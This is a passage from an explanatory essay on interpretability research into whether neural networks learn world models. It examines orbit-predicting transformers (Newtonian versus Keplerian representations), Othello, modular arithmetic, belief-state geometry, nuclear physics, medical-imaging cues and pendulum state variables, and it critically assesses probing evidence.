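It learned this only roughly. A linear probe that Liu and colleagues fitted to the lists in the released network recovered a cell's coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. The grid is 100 times as wide as the Earth's distance from the Sun, so the typical error was about 11 times that distance, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. A circular orbit plotted from the lists broke up into four fuzzy clumps.

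To find out what the quality of this map depends on, the researchers trained small transformers on sine waves, a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits. With V cells and D training symbols, the shortfall from a perfect map was

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

For 10,000 symbols, this gives an R² of 0.99 with 128 cells but only 0.87 with 1,024. If the number of cells doubles, keeping the map equally good takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using more than about eight numbers per cell hardly helped.

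However, the formula does not explain the score of 0.86. It predicts an almost perfect map for 7,000 cells and the 20 billion symbols that Vafa and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues had fitted it to at most 1,024 cells and about 100,000 symbols. When they tried 7,000 cells and up to 100 million symbols, the improvement slowed markedly. Cells near the edge of the grid, where few planets go, may account for some of the shortfall in the original network.

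Cells make the law of gravity harder to learn, but they do not seem to rule it out. Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker", because a network that can't work out distances can't work out gravity. This is too strong, since their probe covered only the lists at the network's input, and a network that predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999 must handle them precisely somewhere. Christou and colleagues kept the 7,000 cells and still improved what their networks learned about force. Their best version raised the average agreement between the predicted and true directions of the force from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect.

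### Keeping a long forecast on course

The simplest way to preserve closeness is to give the network coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to long forecasts, in which the network takes each of its predictions as input for the next. Rounding a position to the right cell can remove a small error, but plain numbers keep it. In their tests, the errors grew until the planet fell into its star or flew off into space.

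They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while still scoring the network against the true next position, so it had to learn to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. Noise with a typical size of 0.1 worked best, for elliptical orbits with half-lengths between 0.5 and 2 in the same units. The researchers then gave networks 50 positions and had them forecast the next 50. With the best settings for each, networks using plain numbers forecast more accurately than networks using cells at every amount of training data. Without noise, the best networks using cells could do better when data were plentiful, which fits what Vafa and colleagues had seen.

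Forecasts made with cells can also go wrong less obviously. For a small test called *Physics 2*, Liu trained transformers with cells on steady motion round a circle, then gave them ten positions and had them forecast the next 90. In the larger networks' forecasts, the object stayed roughly on its circle but began to jump around it. Liu suggests that these networks had learned that the radius stays constant but could not continue the motion. The training records were only 50 positions long, though, so the last 50 positions of each forecast lay beyond the length the networks were trained on.

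### Two positions or a hundred

Plain numbers and noise produced good forecasts but not Newton's model. Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. Each record contained 100 positions of one planet orbiting a fixed star with GM = 1, taken at intervals of Δt = 0.2, and covered at least one full orbit.

They probed the networks for the strength and direction of the force, and for the lengths of the ellipse's two axes. They also probed for the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, an arrow that points from the star to the planet's closest approach and is longer for more elongated orbits. The table gives the approximate R² of the best readings:

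| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate results, more Keplerian the longer they were. The networks with longer contexts also made better long-range forecasts.

A calculation by hand shows why two positions can be enough for Newton's model. The Newtonian step is

next = 2·current − previous − GM·r·Δt²/|r|³

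where r is the arrow from the star to the current position. Suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1 is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.9801, −0.1987). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity shifts it towards the star by 0.2² = 0.04, so the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987), about 0.0001 away.

A Keplerian model would use all 100 positions. For any ellipse with the star at a focus, the planet's distance from the star is

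|r| = p − e₁·x − e₂·y

where x and y are the planet's coordinates, and p, e₁ and e₂ are three numbers that fix the ellipse's size, shape and orientation. Three positions would determine them, so a hundred allow the model to average out errors. On the circle, p is 1 and the other two are 0. By Kepler's third law, an orbit of this size takes 2π, or 6.28, units of time. One step therefore covers 3.2 per cent of the circle, or 11.5 degrees, and takes the planet to (0.9801, 0.1987), correct to four decimal places.

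The difference grows over a long forecast. Fifty repetitions of the Newtonian step put the planet about 0.07 ahead of its true place, because each step treats the pull as constant while the planet moves. Errors in the input matter far more. If the current position is only 0.01 too far forward, the speed calculated from two positions is 5 per cent too high, and the resulting orbit takes about 18 per cent too long. An ellipse fitted to a hundred positions hardly changes when one of them is slightly wrong. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute their Keplerian networks' better forecasts to greater robustness to noise.

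Their evidence for the two models comes only from linear probes, and they did not change any activations to see whether the forecasts changed too. For the network with two positions, a good reading of the force is almost inevitable, because any accurate forecast implies the force. The poorer reading from the network with a hundred positions does need explaining, because that network forecast better. It suggests a different method, but it doesn't show that the network calculates with the ellipse. Liao and Cao also tested networks that had to work out a system's energy from a window of past observations. A probe could read the energy with an R² of 0.98, yet overwriting it had almost no effect on the next prediction (a correlation of 0.02). The length of a planet's ellipse depends only on the planet's energy and the star's mass, so a probe could likewise read the length from a network that doesn't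 use it.

The network with two positions also can't be following the one-step formula everywhere. The smallest and most elongated orbits in the data pass within 0.1 of the star, where the formula would shift the planet by 4 units in a single step, even though the whole orbit is only 1 unit long. The network must have either learned a better rule for close approaches or predicted them badly. Calling it "Newtonian" here means only that the force can be read from it precisely, not that it has been shown to step the motion forward as a physicist would.

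### Did the designers choose the law?

One objection is that limiting the context to two positions builds the Newtonian answer into the experiment. Liu and colleagues chose two because they knew the Newtonian step needs exactly that many. They also gave every star the same mass. If the masses had varied, the network would have needed a third position to work out the star's pull, since a planet at the same place with the same velocity curves more sharply round a heavier star.

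Still, Liu and colleagues supplied much less than Lemos and colleagues did. Their design doesn't specify that the pull points at the star or falls off with the square of the distance. A context of two also doesn't rule out Kepler's model. When the star's mass is always the same, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, so the network could have calculated the ellipse and continued it. But the short context removed the main advantage of doing so, which is averaging over many positions.

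Someone who had never heard of Newton could also find by trial that one position is too few and that two are enough when the data are clean. But they would have to value a short history for its own sake, because judging networks by their forecasts would favour a long one.

Flint's astronomers would face that choice with worse data. On Vafa and colleagues' grid, the Earth moves about eight cells in a week, so rounding alone would typically make a speed calculated from two positions wrong by about 5 per cent. In the astronomers' six-monthly records, the Earth moves halfway round the Sun between one position and the next, which is too far for a single step of the Newtonian formula to predict. People who wanted accurate predictions would let the network see the whole record, and judging by Liu and colleagues' evidence, it would probably learn Kepler's model. Flint's presumption in *Reply to Paul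 Christiano on Inaccessible Information* would then be wrong, even though the network had learned something compact and physical. Slow planets are an exception, though nobody seems to have tested them. For example, Flint's record covers too little of Saturn's orbit to fix an ellipse well.

Liu and colleagues conclude that assumptions such as a short memory need not contain much of the law, but that "without them, it is impossible to learn". Their experiments support the first claim better than the second, since they tried one kind of network on one kind of motion. In a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu suggests another approach, training on more varied tasks. Fitting ellipses works for a lone planet but not for chaotic motion, whereas Newton's mechanics covers both. He also proposes limiting some parts of a transformer to the immediate past while giving others access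 to a longer history.

The experiments do not fully support the post's title, which is that transformers "learn Kepler's laws". Liu and colleagues read the ellipse from new networks trained on plain numbers, but they probed only the representation of the cells in the network that Vafa and colleagues released. That network may well continue ellipses, but Liu and colleagues did not look for the ellipses in it.

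Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing requires researchers to know in advance what they are looking for, and they found ellipses in their own networks because they thought to look for them. If they had probed the long-context network only for force, they would have obtained an R² of 0.9 and might have called it Newtonian. Flint's astronomers could make the opposite mistake if they knew about ellipses but not about forces. They could read a fairly good ellipse from a network with a context of two and never suspect that force fitted a hundred times better there than in the long-context network.

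### Planets that pull on one another

These experiments favor Kepler's model, because a lone planet's orbit is a perfect ellipse. When planets attract one another strongly, a long history becomes less useful to a network that fits ellipses. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the context-length experiment with such planets.

Christou and colleagues tested forecasts with several planets, but they made those systems by combining separate orbits with no pull between the planets. Adding a planet still disrupted the forecasts for the others. It would not have changed a Newtonian model's forecasts, because it exerted no force. However, the networks had trained only on single planets, so the unfamiliar data format may have caused the disruption.

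*Why Model Design Still Matters in the Age of Scale* (Keivan, 2026) tested networks on three bodies that attract one another. Among five designs with about 37,000 weights each, a graph network performed more than ten times better than the rest. A transformer with a million weights beat a graph network with 60,000 by more than a factor of two on ordinary test cases. But when all three bodies started out moving in one plane, the transformer predicted that they would leave it. This is impossible under Newton's law, because every pull lies in that plane. The error suggests that the transformer had not learned how the bodies attract one another, despite its greater accuracy on ordinary cases.

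Work on other systems also shows that a model's predictions can be inaccurate and still follow physical laws. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) removed some small added components from a video model that predicts how objects respond to shaking. The model's error for one object grew 4.5-fold, mostly because the object moved as if it were a tenth shorter than it was. The object's motion still passed all three levels of the paper's test for physical behaviour.

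Short contexts may also help with chaotic motion. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) tests transformers on the logistic map, a one-line rule that turns each number into the next and produces either repeating cycles or chaos. The transformer's forecasts had the right period in 73.7 per cent of cases when it could see four past values, and in 24.5 per cent when it could see 255. However, 255 values far exceeded the length of the training sequences, so the researchers caution that the difference does not show that a long context is itself a disadvantage.

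## Do networks trained on other prediction tasks form structured models?

World models may be unusually hard to find in networks trained on orbits, because Kepler's ellipses predict the motion of a lone planet as well as Newton's law does. Researchers have also looked for world models in networks trained on board games, arithmetic, random processes, atomic nuclei, fluids and simulated robots. In most of these cases, they know the true structure and can compare it with what the network has learned.

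### Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and discs change colour when the opponent traps them in a line. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error. A small separate network could then identify from the transformer's activations which squares were empty, black or white. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a disc as the other colour, the transformer mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The transformer had therefore formed a model of the board and used it.

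Li's group found that a linear probe for black and white discs did badly. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues got good results with a linear probe that distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. The first probe had failed because it classified discs by colour, as people do when they describe the board.

Researchers can read the board position from inside the network and still know little about how the network works it out. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues analysed a network of this kind and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each handle particular situations. This is compatible with the board being readable, because a collection of such rules can produce an accurate board.

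Vafa and colleagues found a different weakness in a transformer whose preferred move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. When they fine-tuned it on small invented tasks, it often gave the same answer for different boards, especially boards with the same legal moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.458 at telling these boards apart and 0.625 for boards whose legal moves differed. When they fine-tuned a network of another design to report the whole board, its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the right moves. They suggest that the networks recover only "enough of" the board to work out what is legal.

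The invented tasks covered a narrow set of positions, all from 210 openings that rearrange the same ten moves. In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on simple questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The transformer answered this question correctly 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for an identical network that had not first been trained to predict moves. The transformer had evidently learned a good deal about the whole board from predicting moves.

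Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores on their inductive bias probe also did better on these questions, with correlations of up to 0.97. But they printed the correlations without plus or minus signs. Recalculating them from the published accuracies gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three questions, so the networks with better scores did worse. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of the negative correlation, so the comparison is poor evidence either way.

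### Two ways to add on a clock

On a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In 2023 Nanda and another group of colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to do it with 113 numbers instead of 12. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using rules such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

This is equivalent to rotating by one angle and then by the other. The researchers had not built any trigonometry into the network, and few people would think of adding whole numbers this way.

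*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that solves the same task differently, by placing the numbers on a circle and averaging them. To add 2 and 4 on a clock face, it would find the point halfway between them, which lies in the direction of 3, and give the answer assigned to that direction, which is 6. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the same direction. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9, where the answer is also 6, because 8 + 10 is 18 and a clock shows 6 at 18 hours after midnight. The method is less reliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is close to the centre.

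Which method a network learns depends partly on its design and its random starting weights, and some networks use several methods at once. Both methods place the numbers on a circle, so finding the circle would not show which of them a network uses. Similarly, Kepler's and Newton's models both need a planet's position but use it differently.

There are only 12,769 possible sums with 113 numbers, and these networks learn nothing else. Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else, and their methods seem less neat. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that a language model solved arithmetic problems with a collection of heuristics.

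### The beliefs of an ideal observer

An observer can see a planet's position but must infer the states of many other systems. A hidden Markov model is a simple mathematical example. It moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. An ideal observer who knows these probabilities can work out how likely each hidden state is and update this belief after every symbol.

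Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states, here called A, B and C. Each state emits its own letter 85 per cent of the time, and the process stays in the same state 90 per cent of the time. An observer who starts with no information and sees the letter A should give the three states probabilities of 85, 7.5 and 7.5 per cent. If the next letter is B, the probabilities become about 36, 59 and 5 per cent.

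Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle. When the researchers plotted the beliefs for all possible sequences of letters, they got a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They found a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional activations that showed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the sequences.

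An experiment with a second process showed that a network can track more than it needs for its next prediction. This process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. An ideal predictor must distinguish these beliefs to predict the later symbols. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The researchers could recover the full set of beliefs only by combining all the network's layers. The last layer, just before the output, did not represent it well.

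This suggests another explanation, apparently untested, for Vafa and colleagues' result on Othello. Their transformer may track the whole board in its earlier layers but pass little more than the legal moves to the last layer. After brief fine-tuning on a hundred examples, the model might rely mostly on that last layer and so treat boards with the same legal moves alike.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network used the beliefs they had found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the original network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They fitted an ordinary linear probe and a regularised one, which keeps its weights small. The ordinary probe read the beliefs with an average squared error about 40 times smaller than the regularised probe's. But when the researchers changed the activations along the ordinary probe's directions, the network's predictions hardly moved. When they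 used the regularised probe's directions instead, the predictions changed almost exactly as the new beliefs required, with an error about 110 times smaller.

The reason is that an ordinary probe can put very large weights on directions in which the activations barely vary. Tiny patterns in those directions may help the probe read the beliefs even if the network ignores those patterns. So the network does use something very close to an ideal observer's beliefs, but the usual way of fitting a probe pointed to the wrong part of its activations. Failed interventions like those Liao and Cao reported for bodies in orbit can have the same cause.

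However, the network doesn't compute each belief by updating the previous one, as the ideal observer does. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), examined a single-layer transformer, which processes all the earlier symbols in parallel. Its attention stage, which gathers information from earlier positions, starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each symbol. In one network, the correction shrank by 45 per cent for each step further back. This produces a different fractal, which the next stage turns into approximately the correct beliefs.

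The strongest contrary evidence comes from untrained networks. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states. When the symbols gave clear information about the states, a linear probe recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.925. But a probe on an untrained transformer did almost as well, and one given only the last four symbols did slightly better. In these processes the recent symbols evidently contain most of what an observer needs, and any transformer passes them along. The probe's accuracy therefore did not show that training had created the beliefs.

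X also grouped the activations into four clusters, treated each cluster as a hidden state, and tried to recover the rules for moving between states. Training improved the recovered rules only when the symbols were moderately informative. When the symbols were nearly uninformative, the rules were no better than those recovered from random labels, even though the network's predictions were close to the best possible.

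All these processes are tiny, but *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) applies a similar idea to Meta's general language model Llama 3.2. After the model read about 100 random numbers from one distribution, its predictions approached that distribution. Its activations lay on a curved surface arranged by the distribution's average and spread, and the researchers used the surface's shape to design interventions.

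### Nuclei and fluids

Kitouni and colleagues trained networks on real measurements to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. One property was binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. As in Vafa and colleagues' orbit transformer, each number entered the network as a separate symbol, with no indication that 51 comes after 50.

The trained networks arranged the numbers along a helix, like a coiled spring. When the researchers stretched the helix, the predicted energies shifted by a roughly constant amount. They compare this shift to the term for the size of the nucleus in physicists' standard formula for binding energy. Widening the helix had an effect similar to that of the formula's term for the imbalance between protons and neutrons. The networks also separated even and odd numbers, which fits the tendency of protons and neutrons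 to pair up. All the networks fitted their training data very well, but those that had put the numbers in order predicted unseen nuclei better.

In a late layer, some patterns closely resembled terms in the standard formula. Another resembled a correction from the shell model, a later theory of why nuclei with certain "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons are especially stable. The researchers say they (re)discovered the standard formula by studying the network. This somewhat overstates the result, because they compared the network's patterns with known terms and presented the closest matches. Some resemblance was likely, since the late layer produces the output by a simple weighted sum and the standard formula fits the data fairly well. The effects of stretching and widening the helix are stronger evidence. Symbolic regression on the late layer also produced a new formula that was more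 accurate than the standard one but harder to interpret.

The results for fluids are less orderly. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald examined Walrus, a model from the research group Polymathic that predicts the motion of fluids and other continuous materials. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. It produced more than 20,000 features from one layer. They ranked these features using enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid swirls, to choose which to study.

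They then compared several simulations of shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds. Some groups of features played similar roles in several simulations, but only intermittently, and they did not correspond neatly to the components physicists usually divide a flow into. Walrus also made some structures too spread out and others too concentrated, and the researchers linked part of these errors to particular features.

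This looks like the patchwork that Freeborn expects. But the researchers point out that some of the disorder may come from the tool and from examining only one layer. A single quantity spread over many features would look fragmented even if the network used it consistently.

### Mass, drag and stiffness

Many models that learn from video turn each frame into a short list of numbers and predict the list for a later frame instead of the image itself. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model of this type, and simple probes could recover physical quantities from its lists. Properties that no single frame shows, such as how heavy an object is, are harder to recover.

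Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulation called PokeWorld to test this. A robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness vary between episodes but don't affect how it looks. Drag slows a gliding object, mass determines how much a push changes its speed, and stiffness mainly affects how sharply the force rises on contact. The researchers varied what the networks received and what they had to predict, then fitted linear probes. The table gives the R² for four versions, where a negative value means that the probe did worse than always guessing the average:

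| Input | Predicts, besides its own later lists | Stiffness | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | nothing else | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | nothing else | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Images | touch | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | touch, finger motion | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Stiffness could be read from the network when it had to predict touch, but not when it only received touch as an input. Stiffness hardly changes where the object goes, so a network that predicts only images gains almost nothing by tracking it. A separate network trained to estimate stiffness from the fullest set of inputs reached 0.78, so those inputs did contain information about stiffness.

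Training can even make a quantity harder to read from a network. On recordings from a real robot, a probe could read the current force from an untrained network with an R² of 0.91, because force was one of the network's inputs. After training without force as a target, the R² fell to −0.16. When the network also had to predict force, the R² was 0.88.

How far ahead a network predicts also matters. In one comparison, networks trained only on the next step gave R² values of 0.85 for the object's position and 0.30 for its velocity. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these to 0.99 and 0.64. An object's velocity has little effect on the next frame but much more on the frame 16 steps later.

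Tan and colleagues also measured whether the networks' forecasts depended on each quantity as they should. A linear probe could read drag only weakly in most tests, yet the predicted glides became shorter with increasing drag at almost exactly the right rate. A probe could read drag almost perfectly from another network, trained to predict quantities closely tied to drag, but that network wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. How well a probe reads a quantity therefore does not reliably show whether a network's forecasts depend on it correctly.

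*PhysiCalWorld* (2026) gives a network a short clip of someone interacting with an object, then has it predict what happens next. The network learned to encode the clips so that objects with similar centres of mass had similar codes, although the researchers never gave it the centres of mass. In a separate test with three hidden properties, a version that received their true values during training predicted better than one that did not.

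### What favours a coherent model

Vafa and colleagues tested how the number of possible states affects what a network learns. Their test world, which they call a lattice, is a line of two to five positions. At each step an agent moves left, moves right or stays put, and it can't move past either end. They trained networks on 10 million symbols from sequences of such moves. With five positions, the next move each network rated most likely was always legal.

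The inductive bias probe gave high scores for small numbers of positions, but the scores fell as the number grew. The table shows the results for five positions:

| Network design | Treats routes to the same position alike | Tells different positions apart |
|---|---|---|
| Basic recurrent network | 0.574 | 0.803 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer memory | 0.782 | 0.921 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 |
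| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 |

The decline may be due partly to the number of positions and partly to the network grouping them by their legal moves. With two or three positions, the legal moves identify the agent's position exactly. With four or more, all the positions between the two ends allow the same moves. A network that grouped positions by their legal moves would therefore make no errors with up to three positions and begin to fail at four. With five, the transformer was worse at telling positions apart when they shared the same legal moves (0.626, against 0.710 when they did not). Neither score is close to 1, so grouping by legal moves explains only part of its weakness.

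The transformer did consistently worse on the lattice than the other designs, all of which keep a running summary of their input. Such a summary has to include the agent's position. Flint's imaginary network was recurrent, which might give it an advantage over the transformers in the orbit experiments. The advantage would be modest, because a good summary of a planet's state could still describe an ellipse.

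Varied training also helps, if the variety makes the underlying quantity useful. Kitouni and colleagues' networks predicted every nuclear property better when trained on all of them together. But the helix appeared only when binding energy was among the properties, so adding tasks at random would not necessarily have produced it. In PokeWorld, mass matters because it differs between episodes. If every object had the same mass, a network could build that value into its weights without representing mass as a quantity.

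A network can form an orderly model of a system with many states if the system divides into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five small hidden processes and gave each combination of their outputs its own symbol, 432 in all. Nothing in the data showed that there were five processes. A network would need 242 dimensions to track every joint possibility, but only ten to track each process separately. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the transformer's activations, compared with the 135 that tracking the joint possibilities would have required.

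The researchers then randomly replaced some of the symbols, so that tracking the processes separately would lose information. The transformers still began with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training, as their predictions improved. If transformers treat planets the same way, they would start by tracking each planet separately, as Kepler's model does. They would learn how the planets pull on one another only if those pulls affected the predictions enough.

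## Have networks used structure that people had not noticed?

The researchers who probed orbit networks for forces already knew Newton's law. Flint's astronomers do not, so they are more like specialists whose network has detected something they had never seen. Several such cases exist, in medicine, in films of moving objects and in biology. They differ in whether the network had anything that deserves to be called a model.

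### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

Doctors have looked at living retinas since the 1850s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on 1.8 million retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, they could tell which was which 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97), compared with 50% for guessing.

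The researchers had chosen sex as one of the things the network would predict, so they discovered this ability as soon as they tested it, but the cue it used remained unknown.

To look for the cue, the researchers made heat maps of the areas that mattered most to each prediction. Ophthalmologists who did not know which prediction a map belonged to found that the maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller, weaker networks trained separately, so they are only indirect evidence about the network that scored 0.97. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported a network with an AUC of 0.93, and an accuracy of 78.6 per cent on photographs from another source. The network did worse on eyes with disease of the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision,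 which suggests that part of the cue lies there.

*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) turned such hints into testable hypotheses. The researchers trained their own network and used it to alter photographs until the network classified them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these pictures and heat maps, the researchers drew up 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up on another 400. In men, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more junctions, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

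The second check was essential. Men's optic discs were larger than women's by 0.71 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs, but by only 0.12 in the next 400, a difference that could easily have been chance.

The researchers then asked 26 ophthalmologists to pick the man's eye from pairs of photographs. They were right 51.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing, and 65.9 per cent after about 15 minutes of training. People who had never studied a retina improved just as much. The AUC is the share of such pairs judged correctly, so the trained doctors scored the equivalent of 0.66. This is close to the scores of the researchers' own network (0.66 and 0.73), which was trained on only a few thousand images, but far below 0.97. The doctors' training also included 50 practice pairs with the answers, so they may have picked up cues other than the five differences. The largest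 of the five, an average of 349 vessel junctions in men and 333 in women, would by itself identify the man in only about 58 per cent of pairs.

*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple statistical model identifies the sex of people over 40 with 80.4 per cent accuracy from 42 measurements of the retina. Women tend to have more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener area around the disc. In children, accuracy rose from 56.3 per cent at 8.5 years to 73.1 per cent at 11.5, so the differences may develop with puberty.

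Yamashita and colleagues compare their 80.4 per cent with an accuracy of 97 per cent for AI, but Poplin and colleagues' 0.97 was an AUC. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91 per cent if the network's scores for men and for women follow bell curves of equal width. The unexplained part is therefore smaller than Yamashita and colleagues suggest. But neither they nor Delavari's group showed that the original network relies on the features they measured. So far, researchers have found only small average differences between two groups, and nothing like a law connecting them.

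### Recorded race in an X-ray

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists had widely assumed that X-rays do not reveal it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* because earlier studies had found that diagnostic networks missed disease more often in Black patients, even when the networks received only the image. Their networks predicted race from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99, and of 0.91 to 0.98 on images from other hospitals. Radiologists perform no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

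Much of the study consists of attempts to find the cue. The researchers first tried to predict race from information that might have explained the result:

| What the predictor received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray without its brightest areas, such as bone | 0.96 |
| Whole chest X-ray | 0.97 |

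They then degraded the images. With one ninth of an X-ray, the networks could usually predict almost as well as with the whole. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Even when the researchers shrank the images to 4 by 4 pixels, the predictions remained better than chance. No single region or level of detail accounted for the networks' success.

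Disease may matter more than the low score for diagnoses implies, because a network trained on data in which diseases were equally common in every group had an AUC of only 0.75. But the balanced data may have contained fewer images, which would also lower the AUC.

Later researchers have explained little more of the cue. The workshop's summary suggests that it may reflect differences in general health and disease severity. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether the cue lies in how many pixels have each shade of grey, rather than in the anatomy. Researchers have made more progress on limiting the cue's influence. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that technical fixes of this kind would work, but *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen,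 2026) found that simply cropping X-rays to a box around the lungs made diagnostic networks rely less on race without making their diagnoses worse.

As with the retina, the researchers had trained these networks to find the attribute. A network trained only to diagnose disease might never use it. Gichoya and colleagues write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups, but their experiments do not test that. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, a 2024 study of breast X-rays, comes closer to testing it. Networks trained to estimate breast density and then fine-tuned to predict race reached AUCs of about 0.8, against 0.95 for a network trained on race from the start. However, the networks could have learned about race during the fine-tuning, as the supernova networks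 learned about energy.

### Four variables for a double pendulum

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied networks that have to represent how things change, unlike a network that reads sex or race from one image. They filmed moving objects and trained a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two. Each frame consisted of 49,152 numbers. They wanted to know how few numbers would be enough to describe the motion, and what those numbers were.

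The researchers used the network's activations to estimate how many variables were needed. If the activations depend on d independent quantities, they lie on a d-dimensional surface, and the number of neighbours within a small distance r of any point grows in proportion to r^d. Doubling r gives about four times as many neighbours if d is 2, and sixteen times as many if d is 4. For a double pendulum, one arm swinging from the end of another, the estimate was 4.7. The correct answer is four, an angle and a speed for each arm. The researchers rounded to the nearest even number because positions and speeds come in pairs, which built a little physics into the method. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) later described the flow of a fluid past a cylinder with three variables, which this rounding would have ruled out.

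Chen and colleagues then trained a second network to compress the activations into four numbers and reconstruct the activations from those numbers. Columbia Engineering (2022) reported that two of the numbers roughly matched the angles of the arms, but the other two matched none of the quantities the team tried, including speeds, energies and combinations of them. "We don't yet understand the mathematical language it is speaking," Chen said. When the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but different ones.

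The unidentified variables are probably the familiar angles and speeds in an unfamiliar form, rather than the "alternative physics" of Columbia Engineering's headline. As with the planets, a network may store the state in any mixture of positions and speeds from which it can recover them. Chen and colleagues' paper supports this explanation. They trained a small network to convert the four numbers into familiar quantities, and it recovered the angles to within about 10 degrees and the speeds to within about 90 and 130 degrees per second. These errors are large, but the errors in speed were at most about half those from a standard way of compressing the activations to four numbers.

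This is still a worrying counterpart to Flint's story. The researchers knew what a double pendulum's state consists of and had only four numbers to examine, yet they could not tell what two of them represented. Flint's astronomers would not know the physics and would have more numbers to examine.

### How AlphaFold judges a protein's shape

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins, may be the closest counterpart to the solar-system example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, generally the one with the lowest free energy. To predict that shape accurately, AlphaFold usually needs the sequences of many related proteins as well as the protein's own. The related sequences help because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein. It would have been reasonable to think that AlphaFold relied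 mainly on this evolutionary record and had learned little about what makes a shape stable.

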